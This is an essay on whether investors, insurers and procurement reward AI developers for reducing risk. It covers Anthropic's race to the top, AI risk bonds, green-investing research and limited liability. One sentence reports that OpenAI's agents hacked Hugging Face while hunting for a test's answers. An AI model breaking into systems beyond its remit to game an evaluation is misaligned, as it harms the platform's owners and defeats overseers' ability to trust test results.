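# Whether competition for capital and contracts rewards AI developers for reducing risk

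## The argument and the terms it uses

Frontier developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Most proposals for limiting the harm their models could do rely on governments to write and enforce rules. Another argument relies on financial incentives. Investors dislike losing money and customers dislike products that fail them, so a developer that lowers its risk should raise capital more cheaply and win more contracts. Competitors would then have to follow. On this view, competition between AI companies can encourage caution, although critics usually blame it for haste.

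For the whole argument to hold, five things must happen in order:

1. A developer reduces its risk, for instance by testing a model longer or holding back a release.
2. People outside the company can see that it has done so, and can tell it apart from a developer that only says so.
3. Investors or buyers would themselves lose enough in an accident to care about the difference.
4. They act on it, by accepting a lower return on their money or by giving the safer developer the contract.
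5. Competitors copy the practice, or lose ground until they do.

Competition rewards risk reduction only if all of these conditions hold. A developer that tests thoroughly but cannot prove it spends money on testing and gets no reward. An investor who sees a danger but would lose nothing from it has no reason to pay to reduce it.

Caution can also lose a developer business. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, Amodei, the company's chief executive, said that Anthropic held back the first version of Claude, its AI model, for roughly six months because it was unsure of the model's safety and did not want to start a race. OpenAI then released ChatGPT and took the market's attention. Amodei thought the delay had "real commercial consequences".

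### Risk to whom

A developer's risk profile is the likelihood and size of the harms that its models and conduct could cause to itself and to others. These harms could fall on three groups, and the argument works very differently for each.

Risk to the company falls on its owners and lenders. In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors over its use of pirated libraries of books. Kahn (2025), Fortune's AI editor, wrote in *Anthropic is all in on 'AI safety'* that a defeat in court might have bankrupted the company. Risk to customers falls on whoever uses the model. For example, a bank's AI assistant might reveal the bank's secrets to a stranger who asks cleverly enough. External harm is damage to people who are not the developer's owners, lenders or customers. According to the Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*,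 OpenAI said on July 21, 2026, that its agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for open-source models, while looking for the answers to a test that did not involve Hugging Face.

The boundaries between these groups can shift. The authors were also outsiders to Anthropic, and their loss became the company's loss only because they could identify the company responsible and sue it. Where victims cannot do that, the harm stays external. Limited liability means that shareholders can lose no more than they invested, so even if courts worked perfectly, victims would bear any harm that exceeded the company's assets.

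Investors think first about the harm they would bear themselves. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026) quotes Trevor Noren of the investment research firm Sage Road Research, who sees the effect of misbehaving models on Anthropic's ability to grow as a more immediate question than any threat to humanity. This is a good reason to want safer models, but a narrower one than the public has.

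A company's cost of capital is the return it must offer investors or lenders to obtain money, and the risk premium is the part of that return that compensates them for the chance of loss. A safer developer may be able to reduce that premium. The Los Angeles Times put Anthropic's planned spending on data centres and chips at $518 billion. If the company had to raise all of it, lowering the cost of capital by one percentage point would save about $5 billion a year. A low rate does not always indicate a safe borrower, because a weak borrower can get one through credit support, a guarantee by a financially stronger company.

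Procurement is buying by governments or companies through contracts with set requirements, such as safety tests. A government can also require an all-lawful-uses clause, which lets it use a model for any legal purpose without further limits set by the vendor. The US government can bar a vendor's products from certain government work with a supply-chain risk designation. Both the clause and the designation are part of Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. Outsiders can compare developers mainly through their safety frameworks and prospectuses. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which model capabilities trigger which safeguards. A company files a prospectus, or S-1, with the US securities regulator before it sells shares to the public. The prospectus must disclose the risks to the business.

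### Who pays for frontier AI

In late 2026 AI developers raise capital from private investors, the stock market and their own suppliers. Anthropic raised $65 billion privately in May at a valuation of $965 billion, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026), and listed its shares in November. Seven chip and cloud companies agreed to buy another $26 billion of its stock, and Observer's *Dario Amodei Takes Anthropic to Wall Street in Record $81 Billion IPO* (2026) notes that several of them would also sell more chips and computing if Anthropic grew. SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI, raised about $75 billion when it listed in June. OpenAI filed confidentially that month but has not listed; Head Topics' *Anthropic raises $81.31 billion in record IPO, largest stock-market debut ever* mentions reports that it could do so as early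 as 2027. Anthropic sells mainly to businesses. By September 30 it had 11,900 customers that each brought in at least $100,000 a year, up from more than 1,500 at the end of 2025, though the Los Angeles Times reported that two customers without long-term contracts supplied nearly a quarter of its 2025 revenue. OpenAI has focused more on consumers, with 800 million weekly users in late 2025, though Kahn reports that it also counted more than a million business customers. Anthropic passed OpenAI in business customers for the first time in April 2026, according to figures from the payments company Ramp cited in Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026).

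### The race to the top

Dario Amodei and Anthropic are the best-known advocates of the argument, which they call a "race to the top". The phrase appears in Anthropic's September 2023 announcement of its first safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy sorted models by level of danger and required stricter safeguards at each higher level. If a model's abilities exceeded what the company's safeguards could handle, the company would have to pause training of more powerful models. This gave it an incentive to solve the safety problem so that it could train the next model. Anthropic hoped that if other developers adopted the same rule, competition would push all of them to work on safety. Two months later, the introduction to *Dario Amodei's prepared remarks from the UK AI Safety Summit* extended this hope to countries, which could build on each other's frameworks as companies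 did.

Amodei described the mechanism in more detail in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*. His example is interpretability, the attempt to understand what happens inside an AI model. Anthropic worked on it for three or four years with no commercial use for it and published the results. Job applicants liked it. Amodei told those who joined to explain their choice to the companies they had turned down, and interpretability teams soon appeared elsewhere. By his account, some rivals were inspired and others did not want to look like the irresponsible one. Anthropic then lost its advantage and had to find something new to lead on.

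The rewards in that story are reputation and recruits, with almost no role for capital or contracts, and they may encourage practices that no customer would pay for. The commercial version is a separate claim. Time's *Inside Anthropic* reports Amodei's case that the way the company competes in the market can set off the race, and in December 2025 Amodei told Kahn that "businesses value trust and reliability". On this account, research on making a model follow its users' intentions serves both safety and sales. Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025) summarizes the claim: enterprises want models that are easily controlled and understood, and avoiding disaster requires such models too. Amodei added that selling to businesses keeps a developer from being tempted by advertising, which rewards addictive products.

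This is partly right, since a customer who fears leaks has good reason to prefer a model that resists manipulation. But the claim covers the customer's own risk and applies only partly to other people's, because a model that does exactly what its customer asks can still hurt a third party. Amodei is also selling the product, and Kahn attributes Claude's success with businesses largely to better performance on the tasks they care about, above all coding. Anthropic's prospectus is worded more cautiously than its chief executive's claim. According to the Hindustan Times, it describes safety work as "resource-intensive", with unclear returns, and as competing with computing power and staff for limited funds.

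### Markets as a form of governance

*AI Governance through Markets* (Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) makes a broader case that does not depend on any one company's good intentions. It argues for using market mechanisms alongside regulation and examines four. Auditors can check a company's practices against a standard and publish the result, which gives insurers, buyers and investors information to act on. Insurers can charge riskier companies more or refuse to cover them. Buyers can write requirements into procurement contracts. Investors can carry out due diligence, examining a company before they commit money.

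Their account of the incentive fits in a formula for what an uncertain investment is worth to somebody who dislikes risk:

$$RAV = E(X) - \lambda \cdot \sigma(X)$$

$RAV$ is the risk-adjusted value and $E(X)$ is the expected return. $\sigma(X)$ is the standard deviation, which measures how widely the possible returns scatter around the expected return, and $\lambda$ is how much the investor minds that scatter. Suppose two developers each have an expected return of $10 billion, with standard deviations of $4 billion and $8 billion. An investor whose $\lambda$ is 0.5 values the first at $8 billion and the second at $6 billion. An investor whose $\lambda$ is zero values them equally. Tomei and colleagues think that $\lambda$ falls during periods of AI hype.

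The formula also shows two weaknesses in the argument. As Tomei and colleagues say, $E(X)$ counts private returns, so it leaves out harm to outsiders unless someone adds it. $\sigma(X)$ measures surprises of every kind, so a chance of spectacular profit raises it just as a chance of a ruinous lawsuit does. An investor who demands less variance is therefore not necessarily asking for a safer model.

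Tomei and colleagues draw much of their evidence by analogy from other industries. For example, when insurers raised premiums on commercial buildings in disaster-prone areas, owners installed new roofs and negotiated better rates. The early links in the argument all hold in that case because an insurer can inspect a roof, and the insurer who sets the premium also pays for the storm damage. An AI model is much harder to inspect, and its failures may harm people whom no policy covers. Tomei and colleagues claim that standardised disclosures, which would let outsiders compare developers, could make market forces much stronger. They do not claim that those forces alone can adequately protect society.

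### Where the doubters break the chain

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) are less hopeful. Their *International AI Safety Report*, which draws on advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations, lists market failures among the reasons AI risk is hard to manage. They write that companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to their source, and that many AI harms fall on third parties. In their example, when people use a system to make intimate images of somebody without consent, the victim suffers psychological and social harm that is not included in the cost of developing the product.

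Tomei and colleagues also use the term "market failure", but in a somewhat different sense. In their account, much of the problem is that businesses cannot measure AI risk, so they hesitate to buy and investors misjudge what they are buying. Better disclosure would help with that. It would help much less in the case of the images, where the developer does not pay for the harm even if everybody knows about it. Somebody has to make the developer pay, and Bengio and colleagues doubt that existing liability law is enough, because responsibility is spread across developers, application builders, deployers and users.

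They also see problems at other links. Developers often don't disclose what went wrong during training or how a model did in internal tests, so outsiders cannot easily judge which developers are safer. A company that delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to a less cautious one, a problem that game theorists study in formal models of races. Governments face a similar temptation to hurry when they see AI as a contest with other countries. These problems don't show that markets cannot help, but they are reasons to expect markets to fall short when the people harmed have no dealings with the developer. The report makes no policy recommendations.

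The LessWrong essay *Don't rely on a race to the top* accepts more of the argument but still finds it insufficient. It agrees that customers complain about untrustworthy models and that companies hurry to fix them. But pressure on every developer to be somewhat safer does not guarantee that none will be dangerously unsafe, and one careless developer may be enough to cause the most severe harms. As evidence, the essay cites Meta, which published a safety framework 17 months after Anthropic did. It also acknowledges that Anthropic does not appear to have claimed that the race would suffice.

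By February 2026, Anthropic partly shared this doubt. In a review of its policy, Anthropic (2026) counted it as a success that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the first version, but concluded that one company might be unable to put in place the safeguards for much more capable models alone. GovAI's analysis *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* identifies a collective action problem as the main justification for the revision: if Anthropic slowed down and others did not, it would fall behind and less responsible developers could take the lead. The revised policy therefore separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

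## How lower risk could make money cheaper

Suppose an investor can earn 4% a year without risk, and a developer asks to borrow $100 for a year. The investor thinks there is a 2% chance of getting nothing back. At 4% interest, the loan would return about $102 on average (98% of $104), less than the $104 from the safe investment. The developer has to promise about 6.1% to bring the average up to $104. The extra 2.1 percentage points are a risk premium that covers only the expected loss. Most investors want more, because they prefer a certain $104 to a gamble that averages $104. If the developer halved the chance of loss to 1%, the minimum premium would fall to about one percentage point.

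The risk-adjusted value formula from Tomei and colleagues can show how much extra return investors want for taking risk. In the earlier example, an investor with a λ of 0.5 valued an expected $10 billion at $8 billion from the safer developer and $6 billion from the riskier one. If that money arrives in a year and a risk-free investment earns 4%, the investor will pay about $7.7 billion today for the first and $5.8 billion for the second. The safer developer then pays an average return of 30% for its capital, and the riskier one pays 73%.

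Now let λ fall to 0.1, as it might in a boom. The investor will pay $9.2 billion and $8.8 billion, and the average return drops to about 8% for the safer developer and 13% for the other. The safer developer's advantage shrinks from 43 percentage points to less than 5, although neither company has changed. So the reward for lower risk is smallest when capital is most plentiful. Tomei and colleagues add that companies caught up in hype may also underestimate $\sigma(X)$ itself, which would shrink the advantage further.

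The formula treats each investment alone, but most large investors hold shares in hundreds of companies. One company's good year tends to offset another's bad one, so these investors still count the expected loss from a danger that affects a single company, but need little extra return for bearing it. They can't offset a danger that hits many companies at once in the same way. The risk of a data leak at one developer would add little to the premium beyond the expected loss. The risk of an accident that led governments to restrict every frontier model would add more, but a careful developer can't remove that risk alone.

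### AI risk bonds

Ordinary investors have no reason to charge for harm that falls on others. *AI Risk Bonds* (Papyshev, Chan and Migliorini, 2026) proposes a security that would give them a reason. Its design comes from catastrophe bonds, which insurers have used since the 1990s to pass on the risk of hurricanes and earthquakes. Investors in a catastrophe bond put money into a dedicated escrow account, typically for three to five years. The money pays claims if a disaster exceeds a set severity; otherwise, investors get it back with interest.

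In the AI version, the developer issues the bond and chooses the trigger, the event that releases the money. The trigger might be the developer's model causing harm by exploiting a loophole in its instructions, or repeatedly stating falsehoods where accuracy matters. Papyshev and colleagues deliberately give no standard list of triggers, because even developers cannot foresee everything their models will do and a fixed list would soon be out of date. Independent auditors then rate the trigger and the developer's risk management (whether an auditor paid by the developer can be trusted is a separate problem). Investors compare the ratings and returns and decide what to buy. If the trigger event happens, the escrow account pays the victims without a long lawsuit.

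The price comes from a small model. $Z$ is the impact of the AI system, positive if it does good and negative if it does harm, and the trigger $\tau$ is a negative number. Investors lose everything if $Z$ turns out at or below $\tau$. Nobody knows the true probabilities, including the developer, so the price depends on what investors believe. Their beliefs form a bell-shaped curve, the logistic distribution, with mean $\mu$ and a spread set by $s$. The probability that they give to the trigger is then

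$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{(\mu - \tau)/s}}$$

Each investor chooses between a safe asset, which returns $r$ for every dollar, and the bond, which returns $R$ unless the trigger event happens. The investor's dislike of risk is $a$. Money flows into whichever is more attractive until the two are equally good:

$$(1-p)(1-e^{-aR}) = 1-e^{-ar}$$

If $a = 1$ and $r = 1.04$, a safe dollar grows to $1.04. $R$ must then be about 1.078 if investors think the trigger has a 2% chance, and about 1.059 if they think it has a 1% chance. The premium over the safe asset falls from 3.8 points to 1.9, or from $38 million to $19 million on a $1 billion bond. Of the 3.8 points, 2.1 cover the expected loss, as in the loan at the start of this section, and the other 1.7 compensate for the uncertainty. With these values of $a$ and $r$, no return is high enough to attract investors once the chance of the trigger passes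 about 35%.

Papyshev and colleagues prove two propositions about this price:

- $R$ falls as $\mu$ rises. A developer that makes good outcomes more likely pays less.
- $R$ falls as $s$ shrinks, provided that $\tau$ lies below $\mu$. A developer whose system investors understand better pays less, even if the expected impact stays the same.

For example, if $\mu$ is 0, $s$ is 1 and $\tau$ is −3.9, the chance of the trigger is about 2%. Either raising $\mu$ to 0.7 or reducing $s$ to 0.85 cuts it to 1%. The second proposition is more surprising because a developer could benefit from it through disclosure and interpretability research alone. The proviso covers systems so bad that investors expect even the average outcome to set off the trigger. More certainty would then make the trigger seem more likely, but Papyshev and colleagues think such a system would probably face a ban or a boycott anyway.

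A developer could also get the lower price without making its AI system any safer, because moving the trigger from −3.9 to −4.6 also halves its probability. Papyshev and colleagues expect investors to demand a higher return when a trigger is too narrow, but their own equation implies a lower one, because a bond that rarely pays victims is safer to hold. Investors do have reason to avoid a vague trigger, which could cost them money unexpectedly. But the losses from a narrow trigger fall on the victims, so auditors would have to rate it lower on the victims' behalf, and investors would have to follow that rating against their own interest.

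The second proposition also assumes that disclosure narrows investors' beliefs about the system without changing their average, $\mu$. Disclosing a serious failure may lower $\mu$, and if $\mu$ falls far enough, the developer would have done better not to disclose the failure.

The scheme depends on investors judging risk correctly. In the example, the premium doubles when the chance of the trigger rises from 1% to 2%, but Papyshev and colleagues accept that auditors cannot predict what a model will do. Auditors can certify that a developer uses good practices, which is useful but may not be enough for an investor to know which of those two percentages is right. A developer that only persuades investors that it is safe would get the same discount as one that is safe.

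Developers must also choose to issue the bond, and they seem to have little reason to. The money sits in escrow, so it cannot pay for chips or data centres. For the developer, the bond works more like insurance than a loan, and it still has to finance its training runs elsewhere. Limited liability already caps what its shareholders could lose in a disaster. A developer would have more reason to pay for the cover if customers, courts or regulators demanded it.

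AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) makes a related proposal and argues that catastrophe bonds could push developers towards tougher safety standards. Insurance researchers are more doubtful. According to *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026), a market in AI catastrophe bonds has not formed because there is no accepted trigger. An outage or the withdrawal of a model is easy to observe, but may not match the losses people suffer. Tomei and colleagues see the same mismatch in the CrowdStrike incident of 2024, when a security company's faulty update crashed computers around the world. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) points out that these bonds could draw on far more money than insurers have, but at a high price, because investors must put up the full sum in advance. Investors also know much less than developers do. Somebody would still have to assess the risk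 before a bond could be sold, so the bonds could not replace standards and audits.

### Investors who avoid harmful companies on principle

Some investors refuse to finance harm to other people even when it is profitable. If enough of them avoided careless developers, harm to others would raise a developer's cost of capital without any special bond. Most of the research on such investors concerns pollution. In that research, "green" companies have low emissions, "brown" companies have high emissions, and green investors are those who avoid brown companies.

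Heinkel, Kraus and Zechner (2001), in *The Effect of Green Investment on Corporate Behavior*, worked out how green investors could change a polluter's behaviour by refusing to hold its shares. The remaining investors then have to hold more of those shares. Because each of them would lose more if the polluter did badly, they will buy only at a lower price. The lower price raises the company's cost of capital, since it gets less money for the same share of its future profits. If the extra cost exceeds the cost of cleaning up, the company cleans up. Using realistic numbers, Heinkel and colleagues found that green investors would need more than 20% of all funds before any polluter reformed. Evidence at the time suggested that they had at most 10%.

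*The Impact of Impact Investing* (Berk and van Binsbergen, 2025) estimates a much smaller effect. In its formula, the change in the cost of capital depends on the fraction of capital that ethical investors control, the fraction of companies they avoid, and the correlation between the avoided companies' stocks and the rest of the market. In the United States, ethical investors control less than 2% of capital and avoid about a quarter of companies. The correlation matters most, and it is very high. Large portfolios of clean and dirty stocks behave so similarly that some investors will hold more of the dirty ones "for almost no inducement", as van Binsbergen told Knowledge at Wharton.

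The resulting rise in the cost of capital is 0.44 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point). On the $518 billion that Anthropic plans to spend, that difference would be worth about $23 million a year. In Stanford Graduate School of Business' *Why Divestment Doesn't Hurt "Dirty" Companies*, Berk says that even with a trade group's estimate of ethical money, which is almost certainly too high, the rise would be only 8 basis points. Ethical investors would need more than 80% of the market to have a significant effect.

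Berk and van Binsbergen checked this against share prices. The largest social index fund, run by Vanguard, tracks the FTSE USA 4 Good index, which adds and drops companies as their environmental and social records change. If ethical investing had much effect, a company's shares should rise when it joins the index and fall when it leaves. They found little effect on either share prices or the cost of capital.

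### Why other estimates are larger

Cheng, Jondeau and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Green Investors on Stock Prices*, object that many investors never buy the shares that green investors sell. Passive funds hold the whole market in fixed proportions, whatever the price. That leaves a smaller group of active investors to buy those shares, and they want a bigger discount.

Their model has 500 stocks, and green investors drop the five dirtiest each year for ten years. Green investors make up between 5% and 15% of the market, and passive funds make up between 50% and 90% of the rest. At the low end of both ranges the cost of capital of the dirtiest companies rises by 1 to 2 basis points, close to Berk and van Binsbergen's figure. At the high end the effect is much larger, especially if the polluters also share a risk, such as a new climate policy that would hurt them all:

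| Scenario (passive funds at 90% of the rest) | Rise in cost of capital, basis points | Fall in share price |
|---|---|---|
| 15% green investors | 18–24 | 2.8–6.3% |
| 30% green investors | 41–49 | 6.0–12.5% |
| 15% green investors, small shared climate risk | 22–30 | 4.5–9.1% |
| 15% green investors, climate shocks four times larger | 93–136 | 10.8–13.6% |

The last row may be the most relevant to AI. If one developer's disaster could bring restrictions on all of them, their shares carry a common risk, and the investors who remain after others leave would want a much higher return for bearing it. Part of that extra return would compensate for the shared risk, even if no one had left for ethical reasons. Cheng and colleagues find that when shared climate risk is large, it explains more of the difference in returns between brown and green companies than investors' avoidance of brown companies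 does.

This also helps explain why other studies disagree so widely. Cheng and colleagues cite a 2009 estimate by Hong and Kacperczyk that shares in alcohol, tobacco and gambling companies return 2.5 percentage points a year more because so many investors exclude them. They also cite a 1999 study by Teoh, Welch and Wazzan that found the boycott of companies doing business in apartheid South Africa only weakly affected share prices. Differences in returns reflect every reason investors might want higher returns from a disliked company, including fear of lawsuits or new taxes.

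Gormsen, Huber and Oh (2025), in *Climate Capitalists*, studied what companies believe their own cost of capital is. They searched transcripts of investor conference calls from 2002 to 2022 and read 110,000 selected paragraphs by hand, collecting 3,200 figures from 1,200 companies in 20 countries. Green companies began to report a lower cost of capital after 2016, and by 2023 the difference was about 2 percentage points, more than 400 times Berk and van Binsbergen's estimate. Some large energy companies also used lower rates for their green divisions than for their others.

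These beliefs matter because managers act on them. An earlier draft of *Climate Capitalists* explains that companies pay for most investments out of past profits, so their managers must judge what return the owners would want. Gormsen and colleagues do not settle whether the beliefs arise because green companies face investors with different tastes, carry less risk, or have managers who think differently. Frontier developers depend far more on new outside funding, so their beliefs about the cost of capital have less room to differ from what investors charge.

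A small difference in the cost of capital could even mean that investors' tastes have changed a great deal. *Stochastic Social Preferences* (Dangl, Halling and colleagues, 2025) models companies that can see those tastes changing and respond. As green investors gain influence, more companies switch to clean technology, which increases the supply of green shares and keeps the price difference small. Looking only at that difference would miss the companies that had switched. The index test avoids part of this problem by following individual companies as they join and leave the index, but it cannot show how many companies had already changed.

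Dangl and colleagues also find that companies put off the switch when they are unsure how long investors' tastes will last. Switching costs money now and cannot be undone, while the reward could disappear. A developer considering a costly safety programme would face a similar problem if it expected investors to lose interest in safety during the next boom.

### When expensive money makes a company worse

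So far the assumption has been that a higher cost of capital pushes a harmful company to improve. Hartzmark and Shue (2026), in *Counterproductive Sustainable Investing*, argue that it can do the reverse, because clean projects usually cost more at the start and pay back later. They value a project as

$$PV = \frac{C}{r - g}$$

where $C$ is next year's cash, $g$ is how fast that cash grows and $r$ is the cost of capital. Suppose a dirty project brings in $10 million every year without growing, and a clean one brings in $5 million next year and grows by 5% a year. If the cost of capital is 10%, both are worth $100 million. If it rises to 11%, the dirty project is worth $91 million and the clean one only $83 million. The company now prefers the dirty project, although investors raised its cost of capital to punish it for being dirty.

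Hartzmark and Shue tested how companies' emissions respond to their cost of capital, using data from 2002 to 2020. They sorted companies into five groups by emissions per dollar of revenue and called the highest group brown and the lowest green. Brown companies emitted 261 times as much per dollar as green ones. When a brown company's estimated cost of capital rose by one percentage point, its emissions rose by 6.2 tons per million dollars of revenue over the next year. When a brown company fell into financial distress, its emissions rose by about 40 to 75 tons per million dollars. Green companies' emissions barely changed, and they had little to cut, since they emitted only about 5 tons per million dollars on average.

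Getting cleaner might make a company's capital cheaper, rather than the other way around. To address this, Hartzmark and Shue repeated the test with the average cost of capital of other companies in the same industry, which a single company can hardly influence, and found a similar pattern. They also used changes in investors' demand for dividends. When demand is high, companies that pay dividends get cheaper capital for reasons unrelated to how well they are run. In those years, brown companies with high dividends cut their emissions by an extra 43 tons per million dollars compared with other brown companies.

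The direction of the effect is convincing, but its size is modest. By Hartzmark and Shue's figures, an average brown company emits about 1,300 tons per million dollars of revenue, so 6.2 tons is an increase of about half a percent. Even the effect of distress is only 3% to 6%. They measured emissions per dollar of revenue, but a company that loses enough capital will shrink, and its total emissions will fall even if it emits more per dollar. They do not claim that avoiding brown companies does more harm than good overall. A brown company might cut its emissions in the hope of cheaper capital later, but they find that sustainable funds have offered little such reward. The funds favoured large percentage cuts, which are easiest for companies that emit almost nothing.

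Safety research at a frontier developer can resemble the clean project. A higher cost of capital would make work like Anthropic's early interpretability research look less attractive than a product that sells next quarter. If investors withheld money from a careless developer, it might cut its safety team before its sales force. Hartzmark and Shue studied emissions, so this is an analogy, but it suggests that investors should reward a careless developer for improving, and not just move their money to the one with the best record. If most of the danger comes from the least careful company, making capital even cheaper for the most careful one does little to reduce that danger.

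### Keeping the shares and using them

Berk and van Binsbergen estimate that avoiding a company's shares has only a small effect, so they recommend shareholder engagement instead, in which investors keep or buy shares, vote, and press managers to change. Selling shares on the stock market takes no money away from the company. It passes them to another owner, who probably cares less about the harm than the seller did. Engagement also needs a much smaller share of the capital than avoidance does.

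They make an exception for new money that goes directly to a company. An investor can make a difference by funding something worthwhile that would lose money, because nobody else would pay for it, but refusing to fund a profitable project achieves little because others will fund it. For AI, this would mean that paying for unprofitable safety work does more than staying out of a popular funding round.

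In *Influence without Activism*, the economists Kahn, Matsusaka and Shu (2026) found that owners can have an effect even without a campaign. They followed 29 American public pension funds and the emissions of 5,241 industrial sites belonging to 685 companies between 2010 and 2021. They counted a fund as green if Democrats controlled its board or its state's governorship. A company's green ownership could change because of an election, or because a fund had to rebalance after its other investments did well or badly. Neither had much to do with the company's own plans, which makes it less likely that the result only reflects green funds buying companies that were already getting cleaner.

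When green pension funds' stake in a company rose by one percentage point, emissions at its plants fell by about 3% over the next four years. More ownership by other pension funds had no such effect. One point is a large change, since green funds held only about 0.9% of the average company. The green funds did not file more shareholder proposals or vote against more directors, but the effect was stronger for funds that talked directly to management. Kahn, Matsusaka and Shu conclude that managers may try to do what their shareholders want without being forced, so pollution could rise if green funds sell their shares.

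Owners' influence on managers reduces harm only if the owners want less harm, and shareholders who mainly want growth will push a developer the other way. Kahn, Matsusaka and Shu found that power plants cut emissions mostly by producing less electricity, with no sign of new technology. For a frontier developer, the equivalent would be to release fewer models or release them later, and it could lose customers as a result.

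## Harms that investors and insurers do not pay for

Shareholders who care only about money still have a reason to prevent disasters, because a disaster could destroy their company. But they cannot lose more than their shares are worth, so a harm three times as large as the company's value costs them no more than a harm equal to it. They would reward a developer no more for removing the larger danger than for removing the smaller one.

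### The judgment-proof problem

A company is judgment-proof if it cannot pay the full damages a court awards against it. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, worked out how this affects the care people and companies take. Somebody who has $30,000 and might cause $100,000 of harm will treat the accident as a $30,000 loss. An electric utility with $100 million in assets might build a nuclear plant that could do billions in damage and spend too little on its safety, because the utility could never pay more than $100 million.

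Let $L$ be the possible harm, $V$ the value of the company and $\Delta p$ the amount by which a safety measure cuts the probability of the harm. The measure is worth $\Delta p \cdot L$ to society. To the owners it is worth only

$$\Delta p \cdot \min(L, V)$$

where $\min(L, V)$ is the smaller of the two amounts. Take a developer worth $1.5 trillion whose model might do $5 trillion of harm. Cutting the probability by one percentage point is worth $50 billion to society and $15 billion to the owners. If the measure costs $20 billion, the owners lose $5 billion by paying for it, although society as a whole would gain $30 billion.

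The same gap affects smaller decisions. Another $1 billion of safety work benefits society if it cuts the probability by more than 0.02 percentage points, but it benefits the owners only if the cut exceeds 0.067 points, so they will stop adding safety work sooner than is best for society.

Financing terms depend on what the reduction in risk is worth to the owners. If the possible harm grew from $5 trillion to $50 trillion, the one-point cut would be worth ten times as much to society but still only $15 billion to shareholders. Lenders may have even less at stake, because in a bankruptcy a lender with collateral usually collects before accident victims do.

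Even $15 billion may be too high, because it assumes that the disaster would cost the owners everything. If nobody could trace the harm to the developer, the owners might lose very little. Victims would collect far less than $1.5 trillion, because much of a developer's market value reflects expected profits that would vanish in a disaster.

The type of liability also matters. Strict liability makes a company pay for any harm it causes, while a negligence rule makes it pay only if it took less care than the law requires. Suppose that the required care costs $20 billion and cuts the chance of the $5 trillion harm from 2% to 1%. Under strict liability, taking that care saves the owners an expected $15 billion (1% of the $1.5 trillion they could lose), so they skip it. Under negligence, it frees them from liability and saves them an expected $30 billion (2% of $1.5 trillion), so they pay for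 it. Shavell concludes that the problem is milder under negligence.

Courts must then decide what proper care is. Trout (2025) points out in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that courts mostly compare a company with the rest of its industry. If every developer is careless, a company can meet the standard with little care. A company that meets the standard also pays nothing for the harm it still causes, so it has too little reason to ask whether it should train the model at all.

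Trout reviews environmental studies that found strong evidence that companies behave as Shavell's model predicts, but doubts that this is the main problem at the leading AI developers and puts more weight on their race for market share. In Trout's analysis, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could easily survive a $20 billion claim, about the most that insurers will cover for any one company, while such a claim might have bankrupted OpenAI and Anthropic in 2025. Anthropic could probably pay it today, since it held about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments in June 2026, according to Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI. But a disaster could cost far more than $20 billion. The four larger companies had net assets in the hundreds of billions of dollars, so none of them could pay for $5 trillion of harm.

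Trout also describes a model by the economists Evans and Gilpatric in which how much care a company takes depends on what is most likely to bankrupt it. If the main threat is an accident, the company may take more care than society needs, because its owners want to keep their future profits. If the main threat is poor sales, the company takes less care than Shavell's model predicts, because every dollar spent on safety brings bankruptcy closer. The second case probably applies to a small developer that is losing money.

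### Why more risk can make a share worth more

In the risk-adjusted value formula from Tomei and colleagues, investors pay less for returns that are more widely scattered. Limited liability pushes the other way, because it makes a share behave like an option. An option to buy gives its holder the right to buy something at a fixed price. The holder profits if the market price rises above that level, and otherwise loses only what the option cost. Shareholders similarly receive whatever remains after the company pays its debts. If the company has assets of $A$ and owes $D$, its shares are worth

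$$\max(A - D,\ 0)$$

Suppose a developer must repay lenders $100 billion next year. A cautious plan would leave it with $120 billion. A reckless plan would leave it with either $180 billion or $40 billion, with equal probability, which is $110 billion on average. The reckless plan is worse for the company as a whole, but its shareholders prefer it:

| | Cautious plan | Reckless plan, on average |
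|---|---|---|
| Company's assets | $120 billion | $110 billion |
| Lenders receive | $100 billion | $70 billion |
| Shareholders receive | $20 billion | $40 billion |

Lenders know that a company may be unable to repay them, so they charge more or write limits on the company's conduct into the loan. The company may also be unable to pay what it owes the victims of an accident, but they had no chance to negotiate beforehand.

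The effect is weak in a company with plenty of cash and few debts, because its shareholders bear almost all of its ordinary losses. It becomes important when a loss could exceed the company's value, as in the $5 trillion example, or when the company is already in financial trouble. Trout cites studies that found less safe products or more workplace injuries at companies with low profit margins, although those companies may simply have had less money for safety.

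Venture capital funds, which buy stakes in young companies, tolerate even more risk because they expect most of their investments to fail. Suppose a fund puts $10 million into each of 20 startups, and each stake has a 5% chance of becoming worth $1 billion and otherwise becomes worthless. Each stake is worth $50 million on average, even though there is about a 36% chance that all 20 startups fail. If one startup released its product early, its chance of success would rise to 6%, but the release would carry a separate 1% chance of an accident that ruins the company. The fund's stake in that startup would then be worth $59.4 million on average. The risk of an accident hardly matters to the fund, because the startup would probably have failed anyway.

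This applies better to small developers than to the largest ones. Investors who bought into Anthropic at $965 billion could make a hundredfold gain only if the company became worth almost $100 trillion. They also have a great deal to lose, so they have more reason than early investors to worry about an accident that could ruin the company.

### Why extinction has no price

Investors value an asset for what it will pay them later. If everybody dies, shares, bonds and cash all pay nothing that anyone can use. Let $q$ be the probability of extinction before an asset pays out, and $F_i$ the price of asset $i$ if investors were certain to survive. Its actual price is then roughly

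$$P_i = (1 - q) \cdot F_i$$

The factor $(1-q)$ is the same for every asset, so a higher chance of extinction gives investors no reason to sell one and buy another. Zvi notes that Anthropic's shares could do far better than its bonds if the company prospers, but that if it kills everyone, "the stock and the bond perform identically".

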